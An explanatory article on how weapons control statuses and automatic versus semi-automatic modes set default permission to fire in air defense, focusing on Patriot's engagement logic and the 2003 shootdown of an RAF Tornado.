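# Default authority to fire in automated air defense: weapons control rules, the Patriot and Aegis accidents, and autonomous weapons policy

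## Who may fire, and what happens if nobody decides

Air defense is the protection of troops, ships, bases and cities against attack from the air. Its units detect aircraft and missiles with radar and shoot them down with missiles, guns or fighter planes. A crew on the ground or in a ship's control room usually sees a track rather than the target itself. A track is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, its course and a label for what it is and whose it is. The crew also has little time to decide, because an airliner at 900 kilometers an hour covers 15 kilometers in a minute, and a ballistic missile goes several times faster.

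Enemy bombers, friendly fighters and airliners may all fly in the same airspace, so a commander cannot tell every unit to shoot at whatever comes near. Units also cannot ask headquarters about every track and wait for an answer. Armed forces therefore issue standing orders that define what a unit may shoot at without asking.

Since the 1980s, some air defense systems have also been able to run the whole sequence from detection to launch without human involvement. The best known are Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and Aegis, the US Navy's combination of radar, computers and missiles on cruisers and destroyers. The settings on such systems, like standing orders, help determine when they may fire. Together, the standing order and the settings determine the default permission, which is what the crew and machine together will do to a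 target if no person makes a further decision in time. If a crew misunderstands its default permission, people can be killed because the crew didn't act.

### Hold, tight and free

A weapons control status is a commander's standing order that sets which air targets a unit may fire at without further permission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American joint doctrine, defines three. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defense or on an order from proper higher authority. Under weapons tight, which the Joint Chiefs call the normal status, it may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly. The U.S. Army (2020) repeats these definitions in its field manual on air and missile defense. The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition of their doctrine in April 2023,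 according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still lists the statuses as one of a commander's three main tools for running an air battle, along with air raid warnings and direct orders to fire or not to fire.

Weapons tight and weapons free differ only in how they treat an unidentified aircraft, which a unit may shoot down under free but not under tight. Weapons hold is stricter. Under hold, a unit may not fire even on a confirmed enemy aircraft unless the aircraft attacks the unit or someone in authority orders fire.

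The joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, appoints an area air defense commander, who sets the status. This authority can pass to regional and sector commanders and below. Several statuses can be in force at once, for different weapons, volumes of airspace and kinds of target. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a weapons free zone around key government sites while the surrounding areas stay under tight or hold. They also allow one status for ballistic missiles and another for aircraft. The same battery may therefore be free to fire at one track but not at a nearby track that is classified differently.

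Engagement authority, the power to order or permit fire at a target, also varies with the type of target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, short-range units hold it for cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries hold it for ballistic missiles. For enemy aircraft, it normally stays at the sector commander's level or higher. Classification (deciding what kind of object a track is) therefore affects who decides whether to fire. If the software labels an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the decision moves from a sector headquarters, which has reports from many radars, to a single battery, which has only its own radar.

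### What the standing order leaves open

The weapons control status is one part of the rules of engagement, the directives that set out when and within what limits a force may start or continue fighting. The U.S. Army sorts the air defense rules into six categories. The weapons control status determines which class of target a unit may fire on. The other five cover self-defense, the criteria for telling friend from enemy, direct orders about single targets, the level of command that may approve fire, and how closely higher headquarters controls the unit.

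The identification criteria largely determine what a unit may fire at, because they define "hostile" and "friendly." The Army's examples of grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile include attacking a defended asset, appearing to be in an attack posture, and failing to give the right friendly code. If a missing code is enough by itself to make a track hostile, a commander who chooses weapons tight as the cautious option still permits nearly everything that weapons free would.

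Identification can be positive or procedural. Positive identification relies on observing the object, through a visual sighting, a coded reply, or a physical signature that only one type of aircraft has. Procedural identification checks whether a track follows the routes, altitudes and times that planners have published. A track that follows them counts as friendly, while one that strays may count as hostile unless other evidence clears it. A friendly pilot who strays because of a damaged aircraft or an outdated route is therefore at risk under the procedural method.

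Some systems, including Patriot and Aegis, can also assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs say this saves work and time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to fire on friendly forces and civilians, or unintentionally protect the enemy. They give a similar warning about a shortcut that copies one aircraft's identity to others flying close to it.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's equipment replies. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The aircraft's equipment may be broken, switched off, or set to the wrong code, or the aircraft may be civilian and carry no military equipment. Many small drones also carry no IFF. The Joint Chiefs therefore ask for published procedures on where pilots turn the equipment on and off, and for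 a way to bring home aircraft that cannot identify themselves. Under weapons free, crews may fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly, so a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder depends on someone recognizing it by other means.

Fire control orders deal with single targets and apply whatever the weapons control status. "Engage" directs or authorizes fire at a named track. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing, and the unit must also keep missiles already in the air from hitting the target if that is technically possible. It is easy to confuse with weapons hold, which is a standing order about all targets. "Cease fire" halts the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight go on to the target. Its usual purpose is to keep two units from firing at the same aircraft. The U.S. Army's 2016 manual *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense* adds "stop fire", which anyone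 in the unit may call on noticing an unsafe condition in the unit's own equipment.

### The exception that survives weapons hold

A unit may defend itself even under weapons hold. The Joint Chiefs treat self-defense as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapons control procedures, and describe it as both a right and an obligation of the unit commander. The U.S. Army techniques manual gives it precedence over all other engagement rules when a unit is under attack. A hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent triggers the right. The Joint Chiefs also say that the force must be proportionate and that the unit should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit.

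The exception's reach beyond the unit is less settled. The Joint Chiefs include the defense of other U.S. forces nearby. In 2025, the U.S. Air Force cautioned that the exception may or may not cover the defense of others, and referred commanders to the special instructions for the operation. If a missile is heading for one of two neighboring batteries under weapons hold, the targeted battery could therefore be allowed to fire while the other is not.

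The Joint Chiefs note that under both weapons tight and weapons free, a unit directly threatened by a missile "of any type, friend or foe, may engage it". The rule makes sense because a stray friendly missile is as deadly as an enemy one. But it also removes a safeguard, since once a crew or a computer classifies a track as a missile heading for the unit, the unit may fire without establishing whose it is.

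A human commander's right of self-defense rests on a judgment about what the other side is doing. A radar measures speed, height, heading and rate of descent, but not intent. Classification software compares these measurements with stored profiles and assigns the label that fits best. One label is anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on a radar and so threatens the air defense crew directly. A fast aircraft descending toward the battery may produce similar measurements. If the software mislabels it as an anti-radiation missile, the conditions for self-defense appear to be met under all three weapons control statuses, even though nobody has attacked. The effect is greatest under weapons hold, which commanders order when they least want anyone to shoot.

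Abolishing the self-defense exception would be unwise. A real anti-radiation missile leaves the crew very little time, and a unit that had to ask permission to defend itself would often be destroyed first. The exception assumes that the crew has judged the threat to be real, and the problem arises when they let the system's label replace that judgment.

### Consent and veto

In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target but does not fire until an operator consents. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. The first is control by consent and the second is control by veto, which writers on autonomous weapons often describe as a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". Both put a person at the console, and they can give the same results when the operator is attentive and has plenty of time. If the operator does nothing, however,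 the system fires under control by veto but not under control by consent.

The same two arrangements exist one level up, between headquarters and the battery. Under what the Joint Chiefs call centralized control, the normal method against aircraft, the battery must request permission to fire on each track and must hold fire if headquarters doesn't answer. Under decentralized control, the battery may fire unless headquarters intervenes. Headquarters monitors the battery and steps in only in exceptional cases, such as to protect a friendly aircraft or to prevent two batteries from firing at the same target.

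A third arrangement applies when the battery loses all contact. Doctrine calls this autonomous operation, however automated its systems are. The battery's commander takes full responsibility for engagements under the rules already in force. The U.S. Army techniques manual adds that scheduled changes to those rules still take effect on time. For example, if a battery loses contact at 3 a.m. under weapons free, with a change to weapons tight due at 4 a.m., it may fire at unidentified aircraft for another hour but not after that.

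The commander's order and the machine's mode are set separately. The definitions of hold, tight and free don't refer to the mode, so any status can coexist with either mode. According to the Joint Chiefs, US forces generally pass the weapons control status by voice and text chat, not over the data links that carry tracks between computers. Someone in the unit therefore has to turn the order into console settings, and the order can change while the console settings stay the same.

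The fire control order "engage hold", which the U.S. Army provides only for Patriot and the ballistic missile defense system THAAD, illustrates the separation between weapons control status and the machine's settings. It prevents automatic fire at one specified target while the system remains in automatic mode. Such an order would be pointless if a change of status automatically changed the machine's settings.

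A status also means something different when a machine applies it. Hold, tight and free are permissions, so a crew under weapons free that has doubts about an unidentified aircraft and lets it go has broken no order. Much of the safety of weapons free in human hands comes from this freedom not to fire. A system in automatic mode will fire at every target it is permitted to engage, provided it has a missile and a workable intercept, unless its designers have built further conditions into the criteria. The Joint Chiefs warn that automated systems are "not infallible" and tell operators to stay aware of the situation and use sound judgment, advice that operators can follow only if they have time.

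### One minute without a decision

A hypothetical case shows how the settings combine. A battery's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft flying toward it, and in one minute the aircraft will be too close to intercept. No operator touches the console, and no order arrives from headquarters.

The description here depends on four assumptions. The crew has matched the machine's firing criteria to the standing order, so that under weapons tight, for example, the machine treats only hostile tracks as targets. A missing IFF reply does not by itself make a track hostile. The battery has authority to fire without asking permission for each target. The machine's criteria include self-defense against missiles, whatever the weapons control status. Real systems differ on all of these points.

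In semi-automatic mode, the system may display a recommendation, but it does not launch under hold, tight or free because no one consents. In automatic mode, the outcome depends on the status. Under hold, the system does not launch because there is no order and no attack on the unit. Under tight, it does not launch because the aircraft is unknown, not hostile. Under free, it launches because nobody has identified the aircraft as friendly or used the veto.

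Now let the software label the aircraft, wrongly, as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar. Everything else stays the same.

| Standing order | Unidentified aircraft, semi-automatic | Unidentified aircraft, automatic | False missile label, semi-automatic | False missile label, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | No launch | No launch | No launch | Launch |
| Weapons tight | No launch | No launch | No launch | Launch |
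| Weapons free | No launch | Launch | No launch | Launch |

The false label changes the outcome in the two automatic-mode cases where the standing order had protected the aircraft. The three statuses now lead to the same result within each mode, so the outcome depends only on whether the system needs the operator's consent to fire or fires unless the operator vetoes it.

The semi-automatic columns show only what happens if the operator does nothing. The label also changes what the operator may do. Before it appears, consenting to a launch under hold or tight would breach the order. Once it appears, the operator has apparent grounds for self-defense under every status, because the system presents the target as a threat to the operator's own life. Semi-automatic mode therefore protects the aircraft when the operator does nothing, but gives it much less protection against hasty, mistaken consent.

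Changing any of these assumptions changes the result. If a missing IFF reply counts as hostile, the system in automatic mode under weapons tight launches at the unidentified aircraft before any false label appears. If the battery is under centralized control and its settings reflect that, it does not launch under weapons free, because it has not received permission to fire at this aircraft. If the designers or the crew leave self-defense out of the automatic criteria under weapons hold, the false label no longer causes a launch there, but the battery also does not defend a silent crew against a real anti-radiation missile. If the commander changes the order from free to hold by radio and no one changes the console, the machine keeps firing by the weapons free criteria (the bottom row of the table) while the crew believes it is under weapons hold (the top row).

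None of this makes "no launch" the safe answer. If the aircraft is an attacker, every "no launch" in the table is a successful attack. The trade can be put in simple terms. Let p be the probability that a track is a real attacker, given its label and given that no one has decided in time. Let L be the loss if an attacker gets through, and F the loss if the battery destroys a friendly or civilian aircraft. Assume, generously, that every launch hits and that every attacker left alone succeeds. A default of not firing then has an expected loss of p × L, and a default of firing has one of (1 − p) × F. Firing is the better default only when

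p / (1 − p) > F / L.

If the two losses are equal, p has to exceed 0.5. If destroying an airliner is nine times as bad as letting the attack through, p has to exceed 0.9. The formula is crude, but it helps explain why commanders separate missiles from aircraft. Few harmless objects share a ballistic missile's flight path, so p is high when the track is sound, and the Joint Chiefs hold that the rules should normally allow immediate fire once a unit detects one. Most unidentified aircraft in busy airspace may be harmless, which would make p lower. The Joint Chiefs accept that a commander facing many simultaneous attacks, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, may have to rely on weaker identification and accept more risk to friendly aircraft so that no attacker gets through; in the formula, this commander is using a higher L.

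The weak point is p, which depends on how often the label is wrong under the conditions of the day. A crew cannot see that error rate directly from the console.

### Why an operator stays silent

An operator may give no input because they agreed with the machine, were looking at another track, or believed that no action was necessary. The worked case does not distinguish between these reasons. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have named two of the ways this goes wrong, largely in studies of aviation.

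Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode a system is in, so that an action has an unintended effect. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) is the standard treatment of the problem, based on studies of airline pilots and their cockpit automation. Earlier work on computer interfaces had dealt mainly with wrong actions, such as giving a command in one mode that suits another. Sarter and Woods extended the idea to failures to intervene. When automation can act and change modes without a new command, a supervisor who has lost track of the mode may not notice the need to intervene. In air defense, the danger is that an operator believes the system will fire only with consent when it will actually fire unless vetoed, so doing nothing seems cautious.

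Automation bias is reliance on a machine's output beyond what its reliability warrants. *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (Mosier and Skitka, 1996) introduced the term to describe people's use of an automated cue as a shortcut in place of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. People miss events that the machine fails to flag, and they follow its advice when other information in front of them contradicts it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a test of this with student volunteers on a simulated flight task. Volunteers with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than those who watched the gauges without an aid. For a missile crew, the second kind of error is more serious because it weakens control by consent. If an operator approves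 whatever the system recommends, the system's label in effect determines whether the crew fires, even though the operator still has to press the button.

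## How Patriot turns a radar track into a launch

Patriot's basic fighting unit is the battery, which has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. The few people in the cabin run the radar and launchers by remote control, so no one else at the site takes part in the air battle. According to *Patriot*, a profile of the system by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, the tactical control officer approves targets and checks that the rules of engagement allow fire. The tactical control assistant carries out the launch, and a third soldier handles communications.

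A battalion controls up to six batteries from a similar cabin. The U.S. Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* places a tactical director and an assistant at the cabin's two consoles. The battalion has no radar and works from the tracks that its batteries and other units send. An air defense brigade and an Air Force control center are above the battalion, and the control center directs Patriot's fire for the commander of the air campaign. The tactical directors at the battalion and brigade settle the identity of tracks over one voice circuit, while their assistants use another for engagements. A third circuit carries data between the computers.

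### From detection to the firing queue

The U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides an engagement into nine steps, from the radar search to the check on whether the target was destroyed. It predates Patriot's ballistic missile role, so its rules concern aircraft, and later software may differ.

The radar stays still and steers its beam electronically across a sector of the sky. When it detects an object, the software starts a track and reports it to the battalion, whose computer compares it with tracks from other batteries. If another battery has already identified the same object, the battalion sends that identity back.

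The software then identifies the track with a points system based on the track's location, speed, IFF replies and radar jamming. It adds points for friendly behavior, such as keeping to a safe passage corridor, and subtracts them for hostile behavior, such as entering a prohibited zone. Every few seconds it checks the total and labels the track as a friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The crew can choose between three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, but cannot change the values in a set. The same flight may get a different label when the crew switches sets.

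A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF, makes the track a "true friend" whatever its score, and overrides even a label that an operator has entered by hand. In most other cases, a label from an operator or a higher headquarters overrides the computer's. Crews can also turn automatic identification off and label every track themselves, but the U.S. Army preferred the automatic method, which it considered faster and more consistent. This setting is separate from the choice between automatic and semi-automatic fire, so a crew can keep the decision to fire for itself and still depend on the computer to label the track.

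Ballistic missiles made classification more important. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), a manual for Patriot commanders, explains that a ballistic missile follows a ballistic path once its rocket burns out, while a cruise missile flies on an engine similar to an airplane's. Software can use this difference in flight profile to tell them apart, but only if the radar's measurements are accurate.

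The crew next sets the weapons control status using three console switches marked hold, tight and free. If nobody selects one, the system applies weapons tight. The crew can also give blocks of airspace their own status, such as a weapons hold zone where friendly aircraft refuel. Under the 1987 rules, a battery in automatic mode never fires at a track labeled as any kind of friend. For other tracks, it applies weapons free and weapons tight as doctrine defines them. Under weapons hold it fires at nothing automatically, although an operator may still engage a hostile track by hand.

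This last rule is stricter than the one assumed in the one-minute case above, where the machine defended itself under every status. Under the 1987 rules, a battery on weapons hold would not have launched automatically at a track falsely labeled as a missile, but it also would not have defended its crew if they did nothing. The software counted the battery itself as a place to protect only if someone had entered it on the list.

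The battalion can change the status at any battery over the data link, and the battery's computer accepts the change without action by the crew. This removes one manual step between a commander's order and the machine's settings. But if the order reaches the battalion by voice, someone there still has to enter it.

The software next ranks the eligible tracks by the threat they pose to defended places, each of which has a priority from 1 to 8. For each track it calculates the time left for a useful launch:

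time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor.

If an aircraft is 70 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 40 seconds to get there, the battery has 30 seconds to fire. The track joins a queue of targets, which the computer reorders every second if necessary. The operator's display keeps the old order until the operator presses a switch. A track number blinks when the displayed order is out of date.

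### The time for a veto

In semi-automatic mode, the queue is a recommendation, and the operator must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the system engages the targets in the queue on its own, but first displays each one for a period called the operator override time, which the crew or the battalion can set from 0 to 30 seconds.

Suppose the aircraft in the example is labeled hostile, the battery is in automatic mode under weapons tight, and a good intercept becomes possible after 5 seconds. If nobody intervenes, the system launches at second 20 with an override time of 20 seconds, or at second 5 with an override time of zero. Both settings count as control by veto, but the second gives the operator almost no time to use it. To judge how much human control is left, one therefore needs to know the override time as well as whether the battery is "in automatic."

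Just before launch, the software checks again for changes of identity and for orders such as "hold fire" or "engage hold". It also sends another IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, while a valid reply in either of two older, unencrypted modes puts an "engage hold" on the target. If the battery's IFF equipment isn't working, the software skips the IFF check and the launch goes ahead. The crew therefore needs to know whether the equipment is working, because without it they lose one of the last chances to save a friendly aircraft.

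The operator can still abort a missile in flight, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and other air defense systems. In the 1987 version, switching off the radar's transmissions also destroyed the battery's missiles in flight, but the battery lost every track. If the software receives no evidence of a kill within a set time after the expected intercept, it records a miss and evaluates the target again, so a crew that doesn't intervene after the first missile may be allowing a second.

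### Who gives the order

The launch procedure depends on both the engagement mode and the method of control, which can be centralized or decentralized. In semi-automatic mode under centralized control, two people must act before a missile launches. The battalion's assistant selects a target and presses a switch. An alert then appears at the battery, where the control assistant acknowledges it and presses another switch.

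If the battalion and the battery are both in automatic mode, no operator at either level has to act for a missile to launch. The battalion's computer picks the target and the best-placed battery and sends the command, which the battery's computer carries out. The battery still has to wait for permission, which is why centralized control is usually considered the cautious method, but the permission comes from the battalion's computer. The people at both levels can only veto the launch.

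A Patriot battery can fire by default at ballistic missiles but not at aircraft. A 1997 U.S. Army manual instructed commanders to fight ballistic missiles in the "automatic TBM engagement mode" (TBM stands for tactical ballistic missile), because the operator has very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a TBM. For a battalion whose only mission was missile defense, the manual allowed fire at aircraft only on orders from higher authority. It also described management by exception, in which controllers step in to prevent prohibited engagements rather than direct each one.

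A battery that loses its links can keep fighting. The U.S. Army provided for batteries to exchange tracks and engagement decisions directly when jamming, a move or an attack had cut off the battalion, but the authority to fire still comes from the rules for autonomous operation. The 1997 manual also allowed for batteries to arrive in a new theater before the battalion's control cabin and start defending against missiles without it. A battery without the battalion lacks a useful check, because the battalion resolves conflicts when two batteries, or a battery and the brigade, identify the same object differently.

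### An inheritance from nuclear defense

The automatic mode was a much bigger step in automation than the semi-automatic one. Hawley judges that Patriot in semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army missile system that preceded it. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard. The only evidence for this is Hawley's memory of that conversation, though the engineer was in a position to know.

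Safeguard was the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, and the United States deployed it only briefly, in the 1970s. It was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to start, the computer largely ran the battle. Hawley considers this a reasonable design for that purpose. In the formula above, both p and L were very high for Safeguard. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly and civilian aircraft, where labels are more likely to be wrong and a mistaken launch can kill a friendly crew. According to Hawley, Patriot's designers included the mode because it was available and might prove useful in some Cold War emergencies.

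Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. The early work supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. He reports that the first guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

The 1987 manual doesn't quite fit this account. The U.S. Army had not yet used automatic mode in war, but in the manual it called automatic the preferred engagement mode because it expected future battles to be very intense. The guidance may have changed in those three years, and Hawley himself recalls that some in the Army had favored automatic mode from the start. The manual also left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures, so practice may have been more cautious than the stated preference.

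That experience came in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds, a crude type of ballistic missile. The number of Scuds they stopped is still disputed. No crew shot down a friendly aircraft, but Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses, which he attributes to classification and identification errors. The Army left the war with great confidence in Patriot, and by his account that confidence turned into unwarranted reliance on automatic mode. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq.

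### How much can an operator steer?

Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It has few decision leverage points, his term for places in the sequence where an operator can influence the machine's logic while it runs. A crew that doubts one part of the process, such as the classification, can't easily take over that part and leave the rest to the computer.

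His criticism seems right about the minute of the launch, but less so about the hours before it. According to the 1987 manual, crews could set zones, priorities and the override time, choose among the three sets of point values, change a track's identity, or hold fire on a single target. But they made most of these choices before the battle. Once a track was in the queue, they could mainly just relabel it or stop the engagement, and both required an operator to notice within seconds that something was wrong. Much of the human control over an automatic battery therefore lies with whoever prepares its settings, who may not be the person at the console when it fires.

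The reply is that a ballistic missile attack leaves too little time for an operator to approve each shot. In May 2023, CSIS recounts, Ukraine's air force claimed to have used Patriot to shoot down a salvo of six Russian Kinzhal missiles over Kyiv. Suppose six such missiles arrive together, the battery has 30 seconds in which to launch, and an operator needs 10 seconds to consider and approve each target. The operator has time to approve only three, and the other three missiles get through. These times are invented, and a practiced crew might be faster, but a larger salvo would overwhelm it too.

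Hawley accepts this. He supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, and warns that operators who trust the system too little and supervise it too closely can also make the defense fail. He objects to using the same mode where friendly aircraft are present without working out what had to change.

Both sides accept automatic fire at real ballistic missiles, and the case for it doesn't extend to most aircraft, which usually leave more time to decide. Setting the system to automatic for missiles and semi-automatic for aircraft seems to satisfy both sides, but it relies on software to decide which targets are missiles. If the software mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, or detects a missile where there is nothing, the system handles the error in automatic mode, which gives people the least time to catch it. The override time doesn't solve this, because a delay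 long enough for a proper check may be too long when the missile is real.

### Newer controls and a wider network

After the shootdowns of 2003, the chain of command imposed the main new restraint. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot, a restriction dating from that war. He doubted that this was practical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask for permission. In the Joint Chiefs' example above, missile batteries hold that authority themselves, so two batteries with the same equipment may have quite different freedom to fire.

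A 2019 upgrade gave the control station new consoles, new computers and better IFF equipment, according to CSIS. It also made the station compatible with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), the Army's new command network for air defense, through which a Patriot battery can engage a target using data from other sensors. The Army first demonstrated an intercept this way in December 2019, when Patriot missiles destroyed two cruise missile targets, and did so again with the newer PAC-3 interceptor in August 2020. In October 2019, it ordered the first six units of a replacement radar, LTAMDS, which covers all directions, while the older radars cover only a sector.

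These changes affect the weakest point in the sequence. If a second sensor detects no missile where the battery's own radar reports one, the crew has a reason to doubt the label. The benefit depends on how the software combines the reports, because a network can also spread one sensor's error to every battery that receives its tracks.

CSIS calls Patriot engagements "nearly autonomous", with a person needed only for the final decision to launch, but this describes only the semi-automatic mode. CSIS does not explain how the automatic mode works under IBCS, or whether a battery in that mode would hold its fire if data from other radars conflicted with its own.

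## The British Tornado shot down by Patriot, 22 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado, a two-seat strike aircraft returning from a mission over Iraq. British records date the shootdown to 22 March because they use Greenwich Mean Time. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly. An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated alongside the US Army. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the board's findings.

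Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair. The ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF, Mode 4, before the engines started. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the airmen noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. The pilot then began to descend toward Ali Al Salem air base.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had hit one the day before, according to FlightGlobal (2004), and were now monitoring up to 50 tracks. A symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defense. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

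The one-minute figure comes from the Ministry of Defence. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, gives three minutes from the missile label to the hit. The two figures may measure different intervals, since the longer one includes the interceptor's flight. The interval affects how surprising the mislabeling is. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Tornado began its descent at 23,000 feet, so it had lost about 5,000 feet when the interceptor struck. If the label appeared at the start of the descent and the hit came three minutes later, the aircraft was descending at about 1,700 feet a minute, an ordinary rate even for an airliner. If the hit came only one minute later, the aircraft was descending three times as fast and looked more like a weapon.

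### A permission that depended on the label

Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, it had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The Cove reports that the battery's weapons control status was weapons tight, but the British summary does not give a status.

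The software labeled the Tornado a missile, which gave the crew grounds to fire in self-defense. If it had labeled the Tornado an unidentified aircraft, they should not have fired, because engaging aircraft was not their task and weapons tight prohibited it.

The crew therefore broke no rule. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures. Its investigators found no negligence, and the Army disciplined no one. The crew's right to fire rested on their belief that a missile was coming, and that belief came from the Patriot system.

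The Board judged that the self-defense rules were not robust enough to keep a friendly aircraft from being labeled a missile and shot down. Caplin (2004), a junior defense minister, told Parliament that this was true for friendly aircraft without working IFF. Rules of engagement can require a crew to have further evidence before acting on the software's label, though they cannot stop the software from mislabeling a track. This crew's rules evidently did not require enough evidence.

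The Cove recommends adjusting both the rules of engagement and the weapons control status when a battery has to fight in isolation. Changing the status alone would not have stopped this crew from firing at the track, because crews may fire in self-defense even under weapons hold. Preventing the shot would have required narrowing the self-defense rule itself and accepting a higher risk of losing the battery to a real missile.

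### How an aircraft came to look like a missile

The Patriot software recognized anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because the designers had based them on the many such missiles in use around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Board thought they should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq", and named them as a contributory factor.

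A made-up example shows how much the width of the criteria matters. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery while the enemy fires one anti-radiation missile, which the software recognizes. If the criteria mislabel one friendly flight in 1,000, there will be about ten false labels for the one true label. The chance that a given label is right is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.09.

If tighter criteria mislabel only one flight in 100,000, the expected number of false labels falls to 0.1 and p rises to about 0.91. If losses are equal on both sides, the rule from the one-minute case above makes firing the right default only under the tighter criteria, although the display shows the same symbol under both sets of criteria.

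The Times reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war, so any Iraqi attack on them classified as one would have been misclassified. The crew could not have known this in the first days, but the people who set up the system had an estimate of Iraq's weapons and could have used it to narrow the classification criteria. If the criteria fit only the expected missiles, however, the system will miss an unexpected one.

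The circumstances seem to have been less unusual than the ministry suggested when it called them "unique" (Flight International, 2004). A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting criteria were so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet them. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, also gives evidence that the Army had been warned. Citing the defense analyst Paul Scharre, Ding writes that operational testing had already revealed the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected the fault or added it to operator training.

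Interference between Patriot radars probably doesn't explain the Tornado's loss. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that interference between neighboring radars created false targets, which the system then matched to real aircraft. Ding finds that such false tracks played no part in this case. The radar was tracking a real object, which the system misidentified.

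### The silent transponder

A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado from being labeled a missile and engaged, so the Board counted the aircraft's failed IFF as a contributory factor. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose. It judged a power supply failure the most likely cause, and some such failures did not trigger the cockpit warning. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* (2007) records that the inquiry lasted 12 months, partly because the Board was waiting for a study of the IFF by QinetiQ, a British defense research company.

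The fault may have been present for the whole flight. The Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. An RAF Regiment Rapier missile unit regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and had logged no fault. In an MIT thesis on this accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) points out that nobody along the route reported a missing IFF reply either. He suggests that the Rapier unit may have had a fault of its own, missed the lack of a reply, or never sent a query.

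The silence also undermined the Patriot crew's one obvious check on the missile label, which was whether the track gave an IFF reply. The lack of a reply appeared to confirm the label, but it added no new evidence because it was already one of the criteria that had produced the label.

The Board also criticized the instructions for flying home with failed IFF as misleading and listed them as a contributory factor. It is hard to see how they changed the outcome, since the airmen believed their IFF was working and so had no reason to follow them.

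### A battery cut off from the wider picture

The battery was operating autonomously because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach the battalion only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery that had voice and data links. The Board judged that a better view of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with no working IFF.

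The Cove reports that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so if the missing data had shown the crew that the two aircraft were flying as a pair, they would have had a reason to doubt the missile label. Digital links also let a crew see the published routes over the radar picture. ZG710 was following the published speeds and heights for its return, which procedural identification relies on, but the people who needed to know this could not easily see it.

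McCarthy argues that the voice relay was too slow for the crew to consult the battalion about a missile that seemed to be about a minute away. But the battalion could have used the relay beforehand to tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria, which the crew could have entered by hand.

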